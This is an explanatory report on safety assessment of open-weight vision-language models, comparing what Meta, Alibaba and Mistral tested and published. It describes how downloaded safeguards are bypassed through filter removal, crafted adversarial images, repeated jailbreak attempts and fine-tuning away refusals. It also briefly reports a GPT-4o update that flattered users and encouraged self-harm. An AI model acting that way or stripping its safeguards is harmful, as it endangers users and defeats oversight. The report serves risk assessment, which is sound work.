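# Safety assessment of open-weight vision-language model releases

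## What changes when the weights of a vision-language model are published?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, read a scanned invoice or answer a question about a chart. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users send it pictures and questions through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Well-known open-weight families that read images include Llama 3.2 Vision from the American company Meta, Qwen-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba and Pixtral from the French company Mistral AI.

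In a safety assessment, usually done before launch, a developer tests what harm a model could do and how well the protections around it work. With a closed model, the developer can assess the whole service, including the filters and the staff who watch for abuse. Publishing the weights lets users run the model without that service and alter the model after the developer has tested it.

Still, there are good reasons to publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

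### The parts of the model

Pixtral 12B, which Mistral released in September 2024, is a convenient example because its technical paper, *Pixtral 12B* (2024), gives the dimensions of each part.

The image encoder is a network with 400 million parameters. It cuts a picture into square patches 16 pixels wide and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 32 rows of 32 patches, so it becomes 1,024 vectors, plus markers that show where each row ends.

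A connector then converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the size the language model uses for each piece of text. In Pixtral, the connector has only two layers. Its published dimensions imply about 31 million parameters, roughly 0.25% of the model's total.

The language model has 12 billion parameters, and Mistral built it on an earlier text model, Mistral Nemo. It processes the image vectors and the text identically, as one sequence, and predicts the next piece of text. A harmful request can therefore be written, shown in a picture or split between the two, and a model that refuses it in one form may not refuse it in another.

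Model families differ in how they connect the image encoder to the language model. In the model card for Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta describes a separately trained adapter whose layers feed the encoder's output into the language model at several points, whereas Pixtral places that output in line with the text. In both cases, the download includes every part. Mistral AI's *Pixtral-12B-2409* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, offers the weights as a single 25.4-gigabyte file. Anyone who has that file can retrain either the language model or the encoder and leave the other unchanged.

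### Which safeguards survive a download

A hosted model usually has several layers of protection. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, checks who its customers are, and uses classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. It bans users who keep trying to get harmful answers and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays for reports of new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse) and updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. Some developers also filter harmful material out of the training data.

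| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps harmful knowledge out of the model | Stays, though a user can supply the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline | Stays until somebody retrains the model |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account checks and bans | Exclude abusive users | Lost |
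| Monitoring | Shows the developer how people misuse the model | Lost |
| Later patches | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who fetch the new version |
| Licence terms | Allow the developer to cut off access | Bind users in law, with no technical force |

Data filtering and refusal training are the only protections built into the weights, and they differ in strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) find that filtering seems to work when it removes whole fields of science and engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxic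 language. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, an open-weight text model from OpenAI, had little effect. A filtered model could also still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. A vision-language model could presumably read the same page from a photograph. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list extending filtering to data other than text as an open problem.

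Refusal training is easier to undo once the weights are published, and retraining can often reverse it quickly. Filters are even easier to bypass, since the user only has to leave them out. Meta's model card states that Llama models are not meant to run in isolation and that developers should add guardrails. This is sensible advice, but a dishonest developer can ignore it. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Pixtral-12B-2409* states that the model has no moderation mechanisms.

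Licences have a similar limit, because the weights work the same for people who ignore the licence. Meta's terms forbid users from bypassing safety measures and withhold rights to the image-reading models from individuals and companies based in the European Union.

Removable safeguards are still useful. The UK AI Security Institute notes that external filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that they give honest developers something to build into their products. But the filters cannot stop a determined person who has the weights.

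### Published weights cannot be recalled

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering that model for download, but it could not change or withdraw the copies already made.

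Mistral released Pixtral both as a hosted model and as downloadable weights. It marked the hosted version as deprecated on 2 December 2025 and named a successor, according to Mistral AI's *Pixtral 12B* documentation page. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model stays available until a retirement date, after which every request to it fails. The company cannot shut off downloaded copies in this way, and its Hugging Face page still listed the weights in June 2026. According to a notice now on Mistral AI's *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024), the company no longer maintains the model, so people who run it should not expect fixes.

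Withdrawing published weights can slow their spread, and a safer replacement may draw users away. But an error in a pre-release assessment of an open-weight model is mostly permanent, which is a reason to make the assessment more rigorous.

### Three kinds of user

How much the loss of safeguards matters depends on what a user is able and willing to do.

Many people will only write prompts and attach ordinary pictures. They can try to jailbreak a closed model too, often successfully. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. With a downloaded model, the same people face no filter or account ban and can keep trying indefinitely.

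A more skilled user exploits white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's answer, so the user can craft an image that pushes the model towards a chosen output without changing the weights. Crafted images are perhaps most useful for attacking other people's products. Someone who runs a model at home and wants harmful answers has a simpler option, but if a company builds a service on the same weights, attackers can inspect the model that the service uses. A crafted image may also work on a model it was not made for, which researchers call transfer.

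The simpler option is to change the weights. A user can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a small set of examples, or edit its weights in other ways until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make the job laborious. Further training can also add abilities the original model lacked.

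These categories overlap. Only one person has to do the technical work of removing a model's refusals, and that person can then upload the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who can only write prompts can download one of these, so the danger from weight editing is not limited to experts.

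### Two measures that need not add up

Tests of safeguards mostly report either the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, or the refusal rate, which is the share that the model declines. The two rates usually don't add up to 100%, so one can't be reliably calculated from the other.

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, each with a picture. The model declines 130 of them and gives harmful answers to 40. In the other 30 cases, it misreads the picture, goes off topic or answers too vaguely to be useful. The refusal rate is 65% and the attack success rate is 20%. The remaining 15% of requests count toward neither rate.

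A vision-language model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses harmful requests or because it misreads images. Suppose a model refuses 65% of 200 harmful requests, answers 20%, and does neither in the remaining 30 cases. If the developer fits a better image encoder and 20 of those 30 failures become harmful answers, the attack success rate rises from 20% to 30% while the refusal rate stays at 65%.

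The refusal rate and the attack success rate can also add up to more than 100%. Some answers open with an apology and then comply. If the tester counts refusals by searching for apologetic phrases and a separate grader judges harm, those answers count toward both rates. For example, if 200 requests produce 120 plain refusals, 60 plainly harmful answers and 20 mixed answers, the refusal rate is 70% and the attack success rate is 40%.

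The measured success rate also depends on the grader's cut-off. In their 2025 example, Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model would give. A tester who wants a single percentage has to choose a cut-off on such a scale. The number of attempts matters at least as much. A request that succeeds 7% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 52% of the time, so two testers could honestly report different figures for the same model.

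### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

Test results support a decision to release only as part of an argument. Engineers in several industries write this argument as a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four groups. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause one even though it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems and matters little for present releases.

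Control and trustworthiness arguments can be grouped here as safeguard arguments, since both apply to models that may have the dangerous ability and rely on something to prevent its harmful use. Filters and account bans are control measures, while refusal training fits best under trustworthiness. In the 2024 framework, both kinds of argument require the developer to have secured the model's weights, a condition that an open release fails to meet from the first day.

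The later example from Clymer and colleagues illustrates this dependence with a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice do serious harm. Because an inability argument is unavailable, the case rests on claims that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment and that the developer can correct the deployment within about a month of seeing the risk rise. A developer that has published the weights cannot promise either. Its measured refusal rate may be accurate for the released file but provide little evidence about the copies in use a month later.

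An inability argument does not require secure weights, but it does require demanding tests. The red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists ways someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model; Clymer and colleagues give open release as their example of "unrestricted". The team then designs safer stand-in tasks that any model capable of causing the harm could also do. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on those tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and checks that the model still fails.

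A model that can answer a dangerous question but refuses to may score as low as a model that lacks the knowledge. Retraining it not to refuse distinguishes the two cases. A developer that tests only the refusing version may report a safeguard as an inability, and users can remove safeguards. For open weights, a claim of inability therefore has to hold after retraining.

Even a careful test of this kind covers only the methods the testers tried. Fine-tuning may fail to reveal an ability the model has, and people will later combine the model with better software and training data. The developer of a closed model can watch for such advances and withdraw the model if they make it dangerous. Because published weights can't be withdrawn, the developer of an open-weight model needs a wide margin of safety before release, which means showing that the model also fails at much easier versions of the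 dangerous task.

The margin between what models can do and what would be dangerous shrinks as models improve. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that early safety cases will likely rely on inability, the argument that a model lacks the skills to cause serious harm, and that this will stop working once systems cross dangerous thresholds. Developers of closed models can then argue from their safeguards, but open-weight developers have no equally good fallback. This is becoming pressing in at least one field, cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open-weight models it had tested were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, and that their safeguards barely hindered the tests. These models were far more capable than Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the results do not show that Pixtral is dangerous.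 They do suggest that developers should test each new generation before reusing an inability argument.

Inability arguments also don't cover many ordinary harms, such as writing abuse about a person in a photograph, which even a fairly small model may be able to do. For these harms, a developer can argue from marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This comparison is reasonable, but the baseline changes over time because each open-weight model, once released, becomes one of the existing models against which the next developer measures its own.

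## What did Meta test before it released Llama 3.2 Vision?

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision on 25 September 2024 in two sizes, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Both extend Llama 3.1, an earlier text-only model. The model card is the main record of the safety work, and Meta's launch-day statement, *Connect 2024* (2024), adds some detail.

Some of the evidence in these documents comes from new tests with images, but much of it comes from Llama 3.1 or the wider Llama 3 programme. Meta also assigns some work to the developers who will build products on the model. The table below sorts the main claims. Its last column is an interpretation, because Meta does not divide the claims into inability and safeguard arguments.

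| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Meta trained the model to refuse harmful requests | Same methods as Llama 3 | Safeguard |
| Experts assessed risks to children | Llama 3 sessions | Safeguard |
| Earlier cyber tests also apply to the new model | Llama 3.1 studies | Inability |
| Images are unlikely to add scientific capability relevant to weapons | New tests, added to a Llama 3.1 study | Inability |
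| Meta addressed the risk of identifying people in photographs | New tests and mitigations | Safeguard |
| Meta tested Llama with filters against hostile requests | New tests, including some with images | Safeguard |
| Developers should add filters and run their own tests | None, since this is a duty | Safeguard, if developers comply |

### Results carried over from earlier models

There is some reason to reuse the Llama 3.1 results. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, Meta's team left the weights of a Llama 3.1 model unchanged and added an image encoder. If those weights stayed unchanged throughout, Llama 3.2 Vision should give the same answer as Llama 3.1 to a question without a picture, and the old text tests remain valid.

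Safety tests of a text-only model are much weaker evidence about questions with pictures, because the model's safety training includes no image vectors. Meta says it used the same safety mitigations as for Llama 3, with training examples from human contractors and from other models. The examples included borderline and adversarial requests, and Meta also tried to keep the model from refusing harmless ones. It doesn't say how many of the examples contained images.

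The child-safety work has a similar gap. Meta had a team of experts assess whether the model could produce harmful outputs in this area, and used their findings to decide what further training the model needed. The sessions Meta describes in detail took place during the development of Llama 3. They covered several ways of attacking the model, the languages added in that generation and differences between national markets, but the description does not mention images. Text sessions cannot show, for example, how the model responds when someone asks for inappropriate comments on a picture of a real child. In the launch statement, Meta lists child sexual exploitation among the risks it had evaluated for Llama 3.1 and says that it extended this work to vision. Experts may well have tested such cases, but Meta published no account of what they found.

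To assess the risk of cyber attacks, Meta relied entirely on two earlier studies of Llama 3.1 405B, a text model more than four times the size of the larger Llama 3.2 Vision model. One study examined whether the model made people faster or more skilled at hacking, and the other examined whether it could carry out a ransomware attack autonomously. Meta applies these studies to Llama 3.2 because it considers vision "not generally germane" to cyber uplift.

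Using a larger model as a stand-in is sensible for an inability argument, since a smaller model of the same generation will rarely be more capable. But the card includes only the aims of the two studies, not their results, so readers can't tell whether the larger model failed. The claim about vision is also questionable, because an agent that can read screenshots can operate programs that have no text interface, which could help an attacker. This ability probably made little difference with the models of 2024, but Meta doesn't report testing it.

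NVIDIA's *llama-3.2-90b-vision-instruct*, a widely visible page where developers can use a hosted copy of the larger model, reproduces most of Meta's card. But its entry on cyber attacks omits the name of the model used in the studies and the argument about vision. Someone who reads only this version could easily conclude that Meta ran the hacking and ransomware studies on Llama 3.2 Vision itself.

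### New tests with images

Meta's most specific new finding concerns chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Meta had already tested whether Llama 3.1 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. For Llama 3.2 Vision, it ran "additional targeted evaluations" and judged it unlikely that image understanding had increased the model's scientific capabilities beyond Llama 3.1's.

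As an inability argument, this depends on two claims, that Llama 3.1 was safe enough to publish and that adding image input makes it little more capable of causing harm. The new evaluations address only the second claim. The first depends on the Llama 3.1 study, but the card does not include that study's results, and the study covered only chemical and biological weapons, two of the five kinds in the heading.

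Images could plausibly matter in this area because someone whose experiment has failed can photograph the result and ask what went wrong, which is often easier than describing it. Llama 3.2 Vision could read scientific figures reasonably well. The 90B model scored 92.3% on a test of science diagrams and 60.3% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. Neither test measures practical help in a laboratory, and Meta's conclusion may be correct. But Meta does not name the tasks behind it, give either model's scores on them or state how large an increase would have been too large. It also doesn't mention first retraining the model not to refuse, so any low scores may be partly due to refusals.

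The second new area is identifying people. A model that names strangers from photographs could help a stalker, and a text model cannot do this. Meta says that it took "dedicated measures", including evaluations and mitigations, against the risk of the models uniquely identifying individuals. It warns that models may not always withstand adversarial prompts and asks developers to test for identification in their own products. Meta's argument rests on these safeguards, since it does not claim that the model is unable to recognise faces. It publishes no success rate, list of photographs or description of who was in them. That description matters because testing with celebrities is quite different from testing with private people.

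Meta says that it gave its hosted assistant, Meta AI, additional protection by training it to detect requests to identify someone and by filtering its answers. For downloaded models, Meta recommends considering Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate model, released at the same time, that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

According to the launch statement, Meta also ran broader image tests on each model that Meta itself had fine-tuned to follow instructions. These tests consisted of large automated evaluations and "extensive red-teaming for possible image-input scenarios". The red team included specialists in cyber security, attacks on machine learning and harmful content in several languages. They worked towards goals that Meta had drawn up with subject experts, such as extracting harmful information, and Meta used the findings to improve its tests and training data. This is a sound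 way to find and fix weaknesses, but outsiders have little idea how many remained because Meta does not report how often the red team succeeded, before or after the fixes.

### Filters in the test, but not necessarily in use

The large automated evaluations are also limited as evidence about an open release, because they did not test the downloadable model on its own. Meta says in the model card that it "evaluated systems composed of Llama models and Purple Llama safeguards". Purple Llama is Meta's collection of safety tools, which filtered both requests and answers in these evaluations.

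This can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model on its own gives harmful answers to 30% of a set of harmful requests, and its filters catch 80% of those answers. The attack success rate is 6% for the whole system but 30% for someone who leaves out the filters. Now suppose a second model gives harmful answers to only 8% of the requests, and its filters catch a quarter of those answers. The attack success rate for its whole system is also 6%. The two products look equally safe in a test of the whole system, but without filters the first model is nearly four times as likely to give a harmful answer.

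Testing the whole system is still useful for companies that intend to use the filters. Meta includes them by default in its reference demonstrations, so a developer who starts from those will have some protection. But the sample code on the model's download page gives the 11B model a picture of a rabbit and a prompt for a haiku, then prints the output without filtering it.

That sample also uses the pretrained version of the model. Meta published each size in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, but describes safety training only for the tuned ones. The risk assessments in the launch statement likewise concern the tuned models. For the pretrained ones, Meta says only that it took measures with the training data to "ensure a base level of safety", without saying what it removed. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse could train a pretrained version to follow instructions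 and would have no refusal training to undo.

### What the published results leave out

The model card gives 38 benchmark scores for the models' abilities but no safety score. It does not report a refusal rate, an attack success rate, or the number of requests in any safety test. Meta also does not say what result would have led it to delay the release or change the model.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Publishing questions about weapons could help people who intend harm, and a public set of hostile prompts soon stops being a useful test because developers can train on it. These reasons apply much less to totals and percentages. Without revealing any prompts, Meta could have reported, for example, how often each model refused with and without an image, and with and without the filters.

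Even then, attack success rates would need careful interpretation. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level test, the 90B model scored 45.2% in the standard format and 33.8% when the question was inside the picture. The 11B model scored 33.0% and 23.7%. The models were evidently worse at following questions they had to read from an image, and they presumably misread some harmful requests too, which would have lowered any attack success rate.

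Neither the model card nor the launch statement describes a test of a modified model, which is the most important omission for open weights. Meta does not report fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, removing its refusals or replacing the image encoder to see what changed. Meta had reason to expect modification, because it offers the safety training partly as a resource for "studying the robustness of safety fine-tuning" and invites developers to fine-tune the models for more languages. Modification would probably also take little compute, since Meta's own instruction tuning took less than 0.5% of the 11B model's training hours.

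Without such a test, the claims about safeguards apply only to the model as Meta released it, and the claims about what the model cannot do remain unproven for modified copies. Llama 3.2 Vision was fairly weak by 2026 standards, so modified copies may still be unable to do those things.

### Duties for developers, and the licence

Meta leaves much of the remaining work to developers. Besides adding guardrails, they should build test sets for their own products, check for risks such as identification, and test and tune their products for safety before launch. Much of this is sensible, because a homework helper and a tool for insurance claims need different rules and Meta can't anticipate every product.

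The licence's use policy forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to switch on functions that Meta disabled. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and that person must then delete the model, though Meta has no technical way to enforce this. The ban could hinder research that Meta says it wants to support, because testing how robust the refusals are may involve removing them, and the policy contains no exception for researchers.

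The model supports eight languages for text alone but only English for prompts with images. Meta treats use in unsupported languages as out of scope, although it allows developers to add languages if they take responsibility for safety. Meta trained the model on many more languages, so it may well respond to a photographed page in Turkish or a question about a picture in German. Meta makes no safety claim about such cases, and a low rate of harmful answers in English would not show that the model is safe in other languages.

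The policy excludes people and companies based in the European Union, but not users of finished products. A European customer can use an American company's app that contains one of the image-reading models, but a European company cannot build the same app under the licence. Meta gives no reason for this exclusion in the licence, the policy or the card, and doesn't present it as a safety measure. In the launch statement, Meta argues that openness lets the community review its models and find problems, but the exclusion may slightly reduce this outside scrutiny because independent researchers based in the EU have no licence to download these models.

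### Meta's later open-weight releases

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise some of its benchmark scores, and that the public version did not perform as well. The benchmarks measured ability, so the episode is not evidence that Meta's safety tests were wrong. But it shows why a safety document should identify the exact model tested, since testing a special version tuned to refuse more often would make the public download look safer than it is.

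Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, launched as a closed model in April 2026. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark for use on ordinary computers. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed version, the model accepts images and text and produces text. The image encoder has about 1.8 billion parameters and comes as a separate file, which users can leave out.

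The safety section of Glimmer's card contains test results, unlike the one for Llama 3.2 Vision. Meta reports six tests of biological and chemical knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and compares Glimmer's scores with those of other open-weight models. On VCT, which tests practical virology knowledge, Glimmer scored 37.0%, Google's Gemma4-31B 43.5%, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B 33.7%, and Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, 48.0%. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, Glimmer scored 80.2%, the highest of the three smaller models and close to Kimi K3's 81.9%.

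From these results, Meta concludes that Glimmer is roughly as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open models, so it is unlikely to enable new threats. This argument is about marginal risk, and readers can check the comparison against the published figures. But Glimmer being slightly weaker than Kimi K3 is little reassurance if Kimi K3 was itself too dangerous to publish. Meta also reports a separate evaluation of the obstacles that real attackers face, which gave a risk rating of "moderate or lower".

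Glimmer received the same rating for cyber attacks and for loss of control, but Meta inferred both ratings because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0. As with Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta used an older result instead of a new test, and in this case the older model was also hosted. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed Muse Spark's deployment within Meta AI and found the residual risk, meaning what remains after safeguards, acceptable. The inference is reasonable if the inherited ratings describe only what Muse Spark can do, but the ratings do not apply to a downloaded model if they depend partly on the safeguards of Meta's own service. The Glimmer card does not make clear which is the case.

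The argument that images hardly matter for cyber attacks would also be harder to make for Glimmer than it was in 2024. Meta designed Glimmer to interpret screenshots and act on them, and the model scored 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well models operate a computer.

Other weaknesses of the 2024 card remain. Meta again tested the model together with filters for common uses, including answering questions about images, and it publishes no refusal rate for harmful requests with pictures. The two scores it labels as safety results measure other problems. Glimmer committed violations in 26.4% of cases on a privacy test, and attacks on an AI agent succeeded 28.4% of the time. Both results fall between those of Gemma and Qwen.

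Meta offers the full-precision weights explicitly for fine-tuning and research, but the Glimmer card describes no test of a fine-tuned model. Meta did test versions it had compressed to fit on home computers, and measured an average accuracy loss of 0.2% or 1.0%, depending on the version, across 15 benchmarks. The card has no corresponding figure for refusals. Glimmer's licence is also much looser. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that has no list of forbidden uses and doesn't ban removing safeguards.

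On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer. Meta exempted Glimmer from its framework for advanced AI on the ground that it was weaker than Muse Spark, but it can't exempt this model for the same reason. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says the model passed its release criteria and received extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own.

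This addresses the problem of modification more directly than anything in the 2024 card, but its value depends on how much retraining the safeguards withstand. The release came with software support for such retraining. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces tools for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

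## What did Alibaba and Mistral publish about the safety of Qwen-VL and Pixtral?

Alibaba and Mistral published much less about safety than Meta did. Their technical reports on Qwen-VL, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral contain many benchmark scores but no test of how the models respond to harmful requests. Mistral warns in Pixtral's model card that the model has no moderation. It has also publicly promised to test its models for child safety, although Pixtral's paper and card don't mention this promise.

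Alibaba and Mistral may have run safety tests without publishing the results. Their descriptions of their training data, training methods and evaluations give some clues about whether they did.

### The first two generations of Qwen-VL

In *Qwen-VL*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a 9.6-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in pretrained and chat versions. They evaluated it on 19 image benchmarks covering captioning, answering questions about pictures, reading text, locating objects and following instructions. None of the benchmarks measures whether the model declines harmful requests. For future work, they plan to add speech and video, make the model larger and have it generate images and speech, but they don't mention safety.

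Their account of the training data is more detailed. The team started with 5 billion picture-caption pairs, mostly from the web, and kept 1.4 billion. It removed pictures that were too small or too elongated, pairs whose caption matched the picture poorly, and captions that were too short, too long, or contained emoji or characters from outside English and Chinese. It also cleaned web-page code and "certain unregular patterns" out of the text.

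None of the eight steps targets violent, sexual or dangerous content. The team discarded 72% of the pairs, which probably removed some of it, but a sharp photograph of a violent scene with an accurate caption would probably pass. The team also kept all 220 million pairs of Alibaba's in-house data and doesn't say whether anyone had screened them earlier.

Bai and colleagues made the chat version of Qwen-VL by training the model on 350,000 examples of instructions and dialogue. They explain how they created examples for locating objects and comparing several pictures, but they describe none in which the model declines a request.

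Meta relied partly on safety tests of its underlying text model, but Alibaba would have had a much weaker case for doing so. Meta left the text model's weights unchanged when it added image input, whereas Alibaba retrained the whole language model. Alibaba also started from an unfinished version of Qwen-7B, because it developed the two models at nearly the same time. That version scored 49.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.2% for the released Qwen-7B. Even a thorough safety test of the released Qwen-7B would therefore have covered a noticeably different model from the one used in Qwen-VL.

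The second generation came out in 2024 in three sizes, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In *Qwen2-VL*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) list "cleaned web pages" among their data sources but don't explain what the cleaning removed. Their instruction data covered documents, videos, image comparison and device operation. Again, they don't mention refusals.

The closest they come to a safety result is a score on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model makes false claims about a picture or misreads visual illusions. The 72B model scored 58.1, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 55.0. Accuracy matters for safety because a model that invents a detail in a medical scan could hurt someone. But the benchmark doesn't test how a model responds to a user who wants to cause harm, and a model that interprets images more accurately may be more useful to that user.

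Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an earlier closed model, so they evidently knew that other developers published safety documents. They included nothing comparable in their own report.

### New abilities without matching safety tests

Qwen2-VL also had abilities that its predecessor lacked, some of which raise new safety questions. Wang and colleagues say it can operate phones and robots. On AITZ, a test of phone use, the 72B model chose exactly the right action 72.1% of the time, compared with 35.3% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues don't report what the model does when a user asks it to use a phone to harass someone, or when a web page on the screen contains hostile instructions.

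Capability tests can penalise caution. GPT-4o did slightly worse than Qwen2-VL in a test of whether models call the right software function after looking at a picture. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4o's "conservative approach" of avoiding external tools when uncertain. That criticism is fair in a test where every question requires a function call, but the same hesitation could be desirable in a product that can send messages or spend money.

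The model also read text in pictures well in many languages. On an internal test, the 72B version beat GPT-4o in seven of eight languages, including Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. Meta had restricted Llama 3.2 Vision's supported image prompts to English, so developers at least knew where its safety claims ended. Alibaba advertised multilingual reading as a strength, so a thorough assessment would have needed to test harmful requests in all of these languages, both as text and inside pictures.

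Alibaba could instead have offered an inability argument, that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but Wang and colleagues give little support for one. They describe the 72B model as comparable to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on various image benchmarks, though it scored 64.5% on MMMU, a college-level test, against GPT-4o's 69.1%. None of these scores measures dangerous knowledge, so the model may well have been unable to help with a weapon. But a developer that claims near-parity with leading closed models can't easily argue that its own model is generally too weak to need safeguards.

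### Qwen3-VL and later Qwen models

Alibaba published *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025. During post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, Alibaba appears to have discarded training pairs that could generate harmful content. That would be a safety measure, but its effect is hard to predict.

A model has already learned most of what it knows by post-training, so removing harmful examples at this stage would do little to remove dangerous knowledge. It could even make the model refuse less often. A filter that discards every training pair with a harmful request would discard a request for help with a crime even when the answer is a polite refusal, leaving the model fewer refusals to learn from. A filter that checks only the answers would keep that pair. The developer would have to send harmful requests to the finished model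 to find out whether the filtering helped or hurt.

The report lists more than 100 contributors alphabetically without giving their roles, so the list doesn't show whether any of them worked on safety.

Meta published biology scores for a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, as a comparison with Muse Glimmer. These scores give some idea of the model's biology knowledge, but not of how often it refuses requests.

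### Pixtral's paper and model card

The evaluations in *Pixtral 12B* are careful but measure only ability. Mistral's team built a benchmark of 92 conversations about images, 84 of which involve charts, tables, PDF pages or diagrams. An AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it for correctness and completeness, so a refusal would presumably get a low mark. The prompts for some of the other benchmarks include the line "You must answer". This is reasonable when testing ability, but the results can't show whether a model would decline when it should.

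In the Pixtral paper, Mistral's team reported that small changes in scoring could greatly change a model's results. On ChartQA, a test about charts, Llama 3.2 11B scored 14.8% when the team required an exact answer format and 78.5% under the loosest rules, which accept some wrong answers. Pixtral's score rose only from 81.8% to 82.0%. Refusal rates could be similarly sensitive to scoring, for example if a grader recognises only certain phrases as refusals. The team's work on scoring shows that Mistral had the expertise to run a careful refusal test and explain how it was scored.

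Mistral AI is more direct, stating in the model card that Pixtral has no moderation mechanisms. Mistral says it looks forward to working with the community on ways to "make the model finely respect guardrails", so that the model can be used where outputs need moderation. The warning is helpful because a company building a product for schools would know it had to add its own protection. But Mistral doesn't say how the model behaves without that protection, so the company wouldn't know how much it needed.

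Mistral also placed fewer conditions on users than Meta did for Llama 3.2 Vision. It released Pixtral under Apache 2.0, the licence that Meta later chose for Muse Glimmer. The download page asked people to share their contact information before they could get the weights. This might discourage a few casual abusers, but the licence allows anyone who has the weights to share them.

Pixtral's card compares it with the smaller Qwen2-VL 7B, which people could already download. Pixtral scored 52.5% on MMMU, modestly above the Qwen model's 47.6%. Mistral didn't use this comparison to argue that Pixtral's marginal risk was small, and it would have given that argument only partial support. Alibaba's report on Qwen2-VL contains no safety test either, so the comparison would show only that Pixtral was not much more capable than another model of unknown safety.

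### Mistral's child-safety commitment

Mistral has promised to do more to prevent child sexual abuse than it reported doing for Pixtral. In an undated statement, *Child abuse prevention*, the company joins an initiative by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two organisations working with AI companies to prevent the use of generative AI for child sexual abuse. The statement lists specific measures, several of which apply to a model like Pixtral.

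| Mistral's promise | What Pixtral's paper and card contain |
|---|---|
| Stress-test models for child-abuse content during development | No mention of such a test |
| Assess models before hosting them and fix any problems found | No assessment or fixes |
| Include a child-safety section in model cards | No such section |
| Detect abusive content in inputs and outputs | A statement that the model has no moderation mechanisms |

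The last row may not be a contradiction, because Mistral could have put filters around its hosted version of Pixtral without building them into the model. The missing section in the model card is harder to explain, because Mistral promises it without qualification in its list of measures, although elsewhere it says only that it will "endeavor" to provide one.

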